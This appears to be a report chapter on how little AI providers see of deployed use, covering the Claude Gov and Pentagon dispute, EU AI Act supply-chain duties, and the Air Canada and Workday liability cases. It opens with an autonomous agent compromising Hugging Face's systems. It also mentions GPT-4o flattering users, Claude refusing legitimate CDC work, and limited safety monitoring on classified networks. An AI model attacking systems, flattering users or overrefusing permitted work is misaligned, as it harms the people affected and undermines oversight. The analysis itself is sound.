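In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, established from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous agent was responsible, but could not identify the model it ran on. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own. According to its later technical report, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July it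 received an internal alert about unexpected model behaviour but saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day it found evidence that its models might have been involved, and when the two companies compared their records, the details matched.

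## Use that the provider cannot see: Claude on a classified government platform

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack by comparing their records. If the system had been Claude running on a classified US military network, Anthropic would have had no records, because the prompts and answers never reach it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all knew more than outsiders did when their own chatbots failed, but on a military network the provider knows least, even though it wrote rules for how the customer may use the model.

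### From Anthropic to the military

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these models reached the Department through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner is Palantir, a data company whose software the Department uses widely. Palantir is therefore the integrator and the Department is the deploying organisation.

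The partners agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) contrasted the raid with guidelines that forbid using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With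 Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Some outsiders, who could not see the operation, were therefore probably also judging it by the wrong rules.

### What each party said

Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Anthropic then said that it "cannot comment" on any specific operation and that every use had to follow its policies. It also said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon (Reuters, 2026).

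Accounts of the exchange between Anthropic and Palantir differ. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic contacted Palantir to raise concerns.

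The court record does not settle which is right. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Department that the company had no objection.

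Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic being unable to see how Claude was used, since a provider with its own logs would not have needed to ask its integrator. But a supplier's question can also sound like a complaint, and Michael cited this one as part of Anthropic's "hostile posture".

### What Anthropic can see and change

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes sworn declarations by its staff that, once the Department has deployed a model through a partner, Anthropic has no continuing access to it and no "direct visibility into how the model is being used". Its staff cannot log in, switch the model off or send changes. The deployed model is a fixed set of weights, so updating it means installing a new one, which the Department and the cloud companies test first. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

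The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic's account of its limited reach is credible despite its interest in making that reach look small, because the government had strong reason to contradict the account and largely failed to. Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence and wrote that it had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

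### The Department's concern

In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later listed, in the Washington appeals court, ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic answered that any of its engineers who worked on a deployed model would receive access only from the Department and under its supervision.

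The concern about what happens before delivery has more substance. Anthropic accepts that it influences the model at that stage. The Department can test what safety tuning has taught Claude to refuse, but only in situations its testers think of. It cannot see how Claude was trained, just as Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses it. But the Department would face the same limits with any model it might buy, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. Anthropic also pointed out that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and kept quiet.

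Influence before delivery normally appears as refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Once Anthropic knew, it worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A provider is likely to hear about refusals because customers complain. If the model does something the rules forbid, and does it well, the people who see the result have little reason to tell the provider.

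The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not give up its two prohibitions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them for real-time permission if it needed an exception. Anthropic denies seeking any approval role. If the Department had made such calls, Anthropic would have learned about the operations that the Department most wanted to keep secret.

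In March 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Judge Lin set aside one designation in August, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of the law, by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. On that reading, Anthropic's inability to see or change anything after delivery does not help its case. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

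### How ordinary customers keep a provider from seeing

Businesses with no military secrets also limit what a provider sees. A hospital that uses a model to summarise consultations may sign a zero-retention contract, under which the provider deletes the text once the model has replied. The provider's servers still process the text, so software can check it in the few seconds before it is deleted. Afterwards the provider has the account name, the times, the model used and the number of tokens. Some contracts also let it keep requests that a safety filter flags. Engineers who later investigate a fault face the same kind of privacy limits that slowed Anthropic in 2025.

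An insurer might buy the same model through the cloud company that already hosts its files. If the cloud company runs the weights on its own servers, the insurer's text can stay there, and the provider may receive little more than the totals it needs to collect its share of revenue. If the cloud company only forwards requests, the provider sees them as usual. The insurer has to read its contract to know which arrangement applies.

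A car maker that wants to keep its designs in the building can run the model on its own machines (on-premises hosting). If those machines have no internet connection, the provider receives no data unless the car maker reports its usage, so a fixed fee is simpler than charging by use. The classified network is similar, except that a partner stands between the provider and the customer.

A provider that releases downloadable weights may not even know who its customers are. It may see a download count, but this doesn't measure use, because one download can serve a million people and others may never be used. Moonshot can enforce the naming rule in its Kimi K2.5 licence only if it learns that a product uses the model.

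| Arrangement | Content | Metadata, such as account and times | Billing volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Yes, and the provider may store it | Yes | Yes |
| Zero retention | Only while the model answers | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud resale, with the cloud company running the model | No | Little or none | Totals |
| On-premises, without a connection | No | No | Only what the customer reports |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | None, perhaps a download count |

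A provider can learn little about a customer's purpose from billing volume. In an invented example, a customer screens the private messages of a million people who each send 40 messages a day of 30 tokens, for a total of 1.2 billion tokens a day. An insurer that processes 300,000 claim files a day, at 4,000 tokens each, uses the same amount. At $5 per million tokens, both pay $6,000 a day. If volume suddenly jumps, the provider has a reason to ask why, but has to rely on the customer for the answer.

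### Rules that the provider cannot check

The two prohibitions applied to the Department indirectly, because Anthropic's partners had agreed to the usage policy. If the Department had broken one, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a partner, a leak or a newspaper, and its claim would have been mainly against the partner. Partners have little incentive to report a customer who pays them.

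Such a rule still has some effect. A customer's lawyers may refuse to approve a use that the contract forbids, and the provider can end the contract if a breach comes to light. The rule also records what the provider considers the product unfit for. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, so a customer that used it that way could hardly claim it had not been warned. The Pentagon's reaction suggests that it took the prohibitions seriously. It ended an arrangement worth up to $200 million over two restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce, although, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon had never said it intended to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon may have been defending a principle, or it may have feared that the restrictions would reappear in the next model's training.

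The rule is weakest against a customer willing to lie. Competitors can also win business by imposing no rule. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Customers have good reasons to keep the provider from seeing their data. Hospitals have a duty to their patients and law firms to their clients, and each extra copy of their text is one more that could be stolen. A manufacturer may worry that its supplier will one day compete with it. A military also fears that a supplier that can see how it uses a model will want a say in those uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, and Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.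 A supplier that receives live requests could also give away an operation by accident, because its staff would know that one was under way.

### What the provider can do without reading the content

Training a model to refuse works wherever the model runs, because the refusals are built into its weights. But the model has only the text it receives to go on, so a customer can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. A customer that has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Refusal training also blocks legitimate work, as the CDC found.

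Automated classifiers can score requests for signs of misuse where no employee may look, but their value to the provider depends on who receives the results. Claude Gov's monitor produces scores that Anthropic never sees. A contract could instead require that the provider receive a weekly count of flagged requests without their text. The count would be better than nothing but hard to interpret. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, a customer that sends a million harmless requests a week will produce about 1,000 flags, which the provider could not tell from 1,000 real violations. Somebody with access to the text would have to examine a sample to find out which they were.

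A contract can give the provider the right to have an independent auditor inspect the customer's records on the customer's premises, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then tells the provider only whether the customer kept to the rules. Software companies have long used audits to count installed copies. Deciding whether a project amounts to mass surveillance takes far more judgement than counting copies, and the auditor depends on the customer for a complete set of records. On a classified system the auditor also needs a security clearance, so the auditor would probably be an official of the same government.

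The provider can also withhold its next model. A deployed Claude model keeps working even if Anthropic objects to its use, but the Department needs Anthropic's cooperation to replace it with a newer Claude model. Amodei offered to help move the Department off Claude if it preferred another vendor. Withholding a model gives Anthropic leverage only at renewal, long after any single operation.

None of these methods helps much in explaining a failure. If Claude misread an intelligence report on a classified network, the Department and its contractor would have the prompt, the documents and the answer, while Anthropic would have the training records. Because the deployed weights do not change, the Department could rerun the same input on the same model, which ChatGPT's users could not do in April 2025. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance before the dispute, so it could help interpret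 the result, but only if the Department chose to show it the case.

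## What EU law requires suppliers to tell each other

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains detailed rules on what the companies in an AI supply chain must tell one another. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing some of those rules and making others more specific. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a dispute like the one over Claude would fall outside it. Product liability law and the courts, not the Act, decide who pays for harm.

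### Who counts as a provider

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The firm that trained the broadband assistant's model is therefore the provider of a model, and the integrator is the provider of a system. The Act calls the broadband company a deployer.

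Many duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. High-risk systems include those used in listed areas such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Broadband refund decisions are not on the list, so most of the information-sharing rules would not apply to the assistant.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't build it, when it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the broadband company started using its assistant to rank job applicants, it would take over the provider's duties. The integrator would then have to give it the necessary information, access and help, unless the integrator had clearly specified, for example in the terms of sale, that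 nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

Under the European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the base model's training, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor must document its changes and publish a summary of the content it trained on, information its customers have so far lacked. A software firm that lightly tunes a model on a few thousand customer chats would stay far below the threshold and have no such duties.

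### What a model provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the information available to three audiences. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities can request technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model and how it performed. An annex requires this documentation to include the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Integrators get a shorter set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

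The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model provider must give integrators. The provider must describe the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and input and output formats. It must also explain how to connect the model to other software and give the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include the safety tuning or any system prompt that the provider adds.

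A more general requirement could fill some of these gaps. The documentation must also give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. An integrator could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing that a hidden prompt changes its answers. The provider could respond that the same provision applies "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect intellectual property rights" and trade secrets. The Act doesn't specify what happens when a limitation cannot be described without revealing a secret.

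Providers of free and open-source models with public weights do not have to prepare either set of documentation, but they must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", the Act's category for the most advanced models.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its documentation form marks which items are for authorities and which are for integrators. A company that signs the chapter publishes contact details for requests, answers integrators' requests for further necessary information within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, and keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years. Those old versions could help an integrator find out what its provider was reporting about a model when a fault appeared, though they would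 only describe the old model, not give access to it.

The Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies, but signing creates no legal presumption that a company has met its obligations.

### Additional duties for high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system has to know a lot about components it did not make. Article 25(4) of the AI Act therefore requires it to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act, but it does not have to cover any particular item, such as notice of model updates.

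The Act waives the written agreement for suppliers that release their tools or components to the public as open source, but not for suppliers of "general-purpose AI models". The maker of an ordinary open-weight model therefore appears to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies that downloaded it without the maker's knowledge. Yet Article 53 does not require the same maker to prepare documentation for integrators.

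The provider of a high-risk system must also give the deploying organisation instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret its logs. The instructions would be a real improvement for a deploying organisation that otherwise sees little of its supplier's work, but they describe the system in general and would not explain a particular wrong answer.

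Logs could help to find the cause of a failure. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and both its provider and the deploying organisation must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists what each entry must contain only for remote biometric identification. An integrator might reasonably store only each agent's output, which the TraceElephant experiment suggests would make causes harder to find. GPT-4o found the decisive step much less often from outputs alone.

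The words "under their control" create a further gap. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a company that calls a component through an API typically cannot reach the supplier's logs. Schnurr also found a gap after serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider of the high-risk system must report and investigate the incident, but its suppliers must help only as far as Article 25(4) and the written agreement require.

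### What changed in July 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties, including all those in Article 25, now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed them mainly because the technical standards companies need to prove compliance were late.

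A high-risk system first sold before those dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling it until then. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Companies will probably dispute whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

Under the amendments, when another company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the original provider's duty to help expressly includes technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes" and targeted access for testing. The amendments also add AI models by name to the list of supplies that need a written agreement. Breaching either duty can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for smaller firms.

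The new list of what a provider must hand over applies only when somebody takes over an existing system. If the broadband company repurposes the finished assistant, it is entitled to information about known failure modes. If another firm builds a new recruitment tool on the same integrator's software, it has to negotiate for that information. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to cover this information in their contracts, along with logging, model updates, support after incidents and audit rights. A large insurer can insist on such clauses, but a small software firm buying a model on standard terms often cannot.

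### First enforcement and the complaints channel

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, some went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither group of requests concerned the documentation that integrators receive. A provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine, again of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

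An integrator that thinks a model provider has broken the rules can report it to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks the integrator to complete and sign a form, explain why it qualifies to complain, give reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. Under a draft procedure reported in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission would have to hear an integrator before closing a case that began with that integrator's complaint.

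An integrator may hesitate to use the channel against a company its product depends on. It may also lack evidence, because the complaint is likely to be about something the provider has not disclosed. The European Commission doesn't need complete proof, since a well-supported complaint can justify demanding documents from the provider. The broadband company and its customers can't use the channel, which is open only to companies that have built a system on the model, and the Commission's general complaints form excludes breaches of the rules for model providers.

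### Testing the law on the earlier cases

The table shows what the Act specifically requires for each layer. Integrators may be able to get more information under the general duty to explain a model's capabilities and limitations.

| Layer | Integrator, from the model provider | Deploying organisation, from the integrator | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | No specific item | Effects on performance, if the system is high-risk | Training methods and aims, on request |
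| System prompts | No specific item | No specific item | The model's prompt, if the provider signed the Code's safety chapter |
| Corpus for retrieval | Not the provider's to disclose | No specific item | Design of a high-risk system |
| Orchestration | Not the provider's to disclose | No specific item | Architecture of a high-risk system |
| Serving changes | No specific item | No specific item | No specific item |

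If OpenAI repeated today the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the AI Office could ask what the training was designed to reward, and might learn about the new signal based on users' ratings. Integrators would be entitled to hear about known limitations, but OpenAI did not know about the flattery until after the release, so no documentation duty would have revealed it earlier. Once OpenAI knew, its duty to keep the documentation up to date would have favoured telling integrators. Article 53 would have given ChatGPT's ordinary users no right to an explanation.

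Most integrators can keep their system prompts secret from everybody, and an organisation that deploys a system has no specific right to read them, even when the system is high-risk. But since the amendments, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems embedded in very large online platforms such as X. It can order the company to give it access to such a system, explain it and preserve data. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI's published prompts did not contain the instructions at fault. The AI Office could now try to obtain those instructions and the code that inserted them. However, it can use these powers only to supervise compliance with the Act, and a chatbot can say something appalling without its maker having broken the Act.

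A legal research tool sold to a European court would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law. The same tool sold to a law firm would not be. The court would receive instructions for use that include accuracy figures, while a law firm would have to ask for them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had not published such figures when Stanford researchers tested their tools.

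Even for the court, the rules on data quality do not cover most of what went wrong in the Stanford tests. They apply to the data used to train, validate and test a model, while the Act classes the passages a search tool retrieves as input data. The rules therefore do not cover an overruled opinion in the corpus. The provider must still achieve appropriate accuracy for the whole system, so it has a reason to fix the corpus, but no rule specifically requires it to describe how it indexes or ranks the documents. Schnurr adds that a retrieval collection may change continuously, so any description of it may soon be out of date.

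**Orchestration.** The rule on written agreements is designed for companies that know their suppliers in advance. Schnurr's example is an agent that calls a search engine or another web service while it works. The service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and the two companies may have no contract beyond the website's terms. Free access does not make the service open-source, so the open-source exemption may not apply. Read literally, the Act then requires a written agreement that the two companies have no practical way to make.

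Anthropic's server faults of 2025 would have triggered almost no duty to tell customers, because misrouting requests did not change the model's architecture, licence or training data, and a few weeks of careless answers would not normally count as a serious incident. An integrator building a high-risk system could ask in its written agreement for notice of changes to how the model is served, and Schnurr suggests that suppliers send such notices without being asked. For the broadband assistant, notice would depend entirely on the contract.

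### Objections from both directions

Schnurr wrote his analysis for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He argues that suppliers who are unsure what they must share may refuse to supply high-risk systems, which would deprive medicine of useful tools. A supplier with thousands of customers could also receive so many vague requests that legitimate ones are delayed. He worries that duties designed for risky uses will spread to ordinary software companies, which may not know where their products end up.

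Schnurr's remedy is for requests to follow existing contracts, so the high-risk provider would ask its direct suppliers, who would ask theirs, and so on up the chain. This is more practical than expecting a recruitment firm to find and sign an agreement with every company behind its software. But information would have to pass through every supplier along the way, and one reluctant or careless supplier could stop it. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not clearly cover requests between suppliers further up the chain. His approach would work only if each company's contract obliged its own suppliers to answer.

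Schnurr also recommends that suppliers be free to rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they market their product for such use or knowingly accept it. This is fair to a search engine that an agent happens to call. It is harder to defend for a leading model provider, because a standard clause could leave many integrators without help while the provider still profits from their ordinary business. The concern about floods of requests is easier to address. Schnurr proposes that a request should count only if it serves a specific obligation, and that buyers should be able to ask for more information about components that affect the system's risks more.

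Trade secrets do not have to block all sharing. Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish harmless information, exchange more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and give the most sensitive ones to a regulator or trusted third party. The last option suits documents about safety tuning, but it would need official guidance because the AI Act requires suppliers to help the provider of the high-risk system directly.

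When negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected that virtual assistants would be too lightly regulated because they do not count as high-risk. The broadband assistant supports this objection. Under the Act, the integrator gets the model's basic documentation, but the broadband company gets no instructions, logs or list of known failures, and the customer gets only a notice that she is talking to a machine.

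Applying the high-risk rules to a £32 refund would be excessive, because a wrong bill is usually easy to correct, while recruitment and credit decisions can change people's lives. But whether a system is covered depends on its purpose, not on how many people it affects. An assistant that gave a million customers slightly wrong refunds would still fall outside the high-risk rules, and the broadband company would depend on its contract to find out why the refunds were wrong.

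## Liability when the cause cannot be shown: Air Canada, Workday and the new EU rules

The broadband customer can see that her refund is wrong but not why. If she goes to court, she normally has to prove her case, and the records that would explain the mistake belong to companies she may never have heard of. An engineer can leave a cause unresolved, but a judge has to decide who bears the loss. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's answer, regardless of what had produced it. A court in California has let job applicants suing Workday argue from the pattern of their rejections. New EU rules will soon let courts presume some of what a claimant cannot prove.

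### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the website's chatbot as saying that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

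Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay.

The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and it decided this one on written evidence alone. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for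 everything there.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. How the chatbot worked might have mattered to whether Air Canada was careless, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about it. Rivers judged the airline on what was visible from outside the company. Two parts of its website contradicted each other, and it could not explain why a customer should have trusted one more than the other, or checked one against the other. He did not need to know whether the fault lay in a model, an outdated document or a scripted reply, or which company had built the chatbot.

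Air Canada's poor defence makes the decision look broader than it is. The claim depended on carelessness, so an airline with records of thorough testing might have defended itself successfully. Rivers did not have to consider that possibility, and other courts are not bound by his decision.

Missing evidence did count directly against Air Canada when Rivers set the damages. Moffatt reported that an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. Air Canada denied all of Moffatt's allegations but gave no other figure. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning that he assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because it would not have helped its case. He did this only for the fare, not for the chatbot. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award is probably C$10 too low, because he added ticket prices of C$794.98 and C$845.38 and got C$1,630.36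 instead of C$1,640.36.

The same approach might give the broadband customer less than she expects. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the claimant where she would have been without the false statement. If the company owed her £24 and the assistant promised £32, she would have to show that she acted on the promise, perhaps by renewing her contract. Otherwise she has lost nothing by believing it, and would need another legal ground for claiming the extra £8.

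### What a job applicant can see

Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, but a job applicant usually has only a rejection email. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. He is Black, over forty and has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

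The lawsuit concerns three features of the software. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a label for the match, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application matches the job, and Fetch suggests people for open posts, including past applicants. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

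Each employer decides whether to turn these features on. Applicants normally see neither the setting nor the label, so they cannot tell whether the software played any part in their rejection. Few people have sued over such tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest this may be partly because many applicants do not know employers use them.

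### The vendor as the employers' agent

American laws against discrimination in hiring mainly bind employers, and Workday argued that they did not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she reasoned that a company can be liable as an agent if employers hand over a traditional part of their job to it, such as rejecting applicants.

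At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers using it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if the vendor could not be liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The employers' inability to see inside the tool thus became a reason to extend liability to the vendor.

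The theory does not cover every company whose software an employer uses in hiring. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in the decision. An email company that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Lin treated Workday differently because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Workday's liability therefore depends partly on how its tools work, which outsiders cannot see.

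Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claim is for disparate impact, which requires no intent. The applicants must identify a hiring practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. They do not have to identify the component at fault, such as the training data or the ranking, if they can prove that Workday's screening as a whole disadvantages older people.

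At that early stage Mobley needed only a plausible case. Lin accepted as sufficient more than a hundred rejections across many industries, with Workday as the common factor, and rejection emails sent in the middle of the night. This evidence would be weak at trial, because employers turn down most applicants and a rejection at 1:50 a.m. could come from a simple rule the employer had set, such as requiring a certain licence. In that case Workday would be in the position of the spreadsheet's maker.

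### What the court ordered disclosed

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. It acknowledged that it could see which customers had switched on AI features. It also hosted the applicants' data, but its contracts barred it from opening confidential records without a court order. Lin thought at the time that Workday would probably be able to obtain the information needed.

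Workday also fought over its customer list. In July 2025 Lin required it to identify the customers using HiredScore's features, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She accepted that revealing its general customer list could harm the company, and had it give a list of employers to an administrator by 10 September, as HR Dive reported. Mobley's lawyers received a customer list on 7 October. By January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any of those employers, which left some of the evidence uncollected. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

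On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued the most important ruling on evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes how she divided it.

| Evidence | Workday's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's tests of its tools for bias | Its lawyers chose the data and used the results for legal advice | Workday may keep them secret |
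| Applicants' data | It belongs to the employers | Workday need not produce it |
| Workday's filings about its own workforce | Irrelevant and burdensome to produce | Workday must produce them |

Beeler ordered Workday to produce its workforce filings because the company uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the filings may show whether it knew of differences between groups.

The bias tests fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between a client and its lawyers. Workday had published a fact sheet saying it tests its tools for bias, but Beeler did not think that merely mentioning the tests gave up that protection. A vendor can therefore reassure customers that it tests for bias and still refuse to show an injured applicant the results. Privilege may also encourage companies to look for problems honestly, since they know the findings will not become evidence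 against them. But Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests to keep them privileged, and if vendors follow that advice, applicants will see fewer results.

Workday did not have to produce the applicants' data because a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The data sat on Workday's servers, but Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Its customers own the data and can ask a court to stop Workday from releasing it. Yet some of the employers that the plaintiffs had eventually subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. Favro, in *AI Governance*, concludes that companies can limit what they have to disclose by writing contracts that restrict their own access to customers' data.

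### Where the case stands

Workday has lost most of its attempts to narrow the claims. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination, HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed claims under California law from people who neither live in the state nor applied for jobs there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* attributes this to the allegation that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Lin has not yet decided whether the applicants can sue as a class, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* described the June ruling as clearing the way for a class action.

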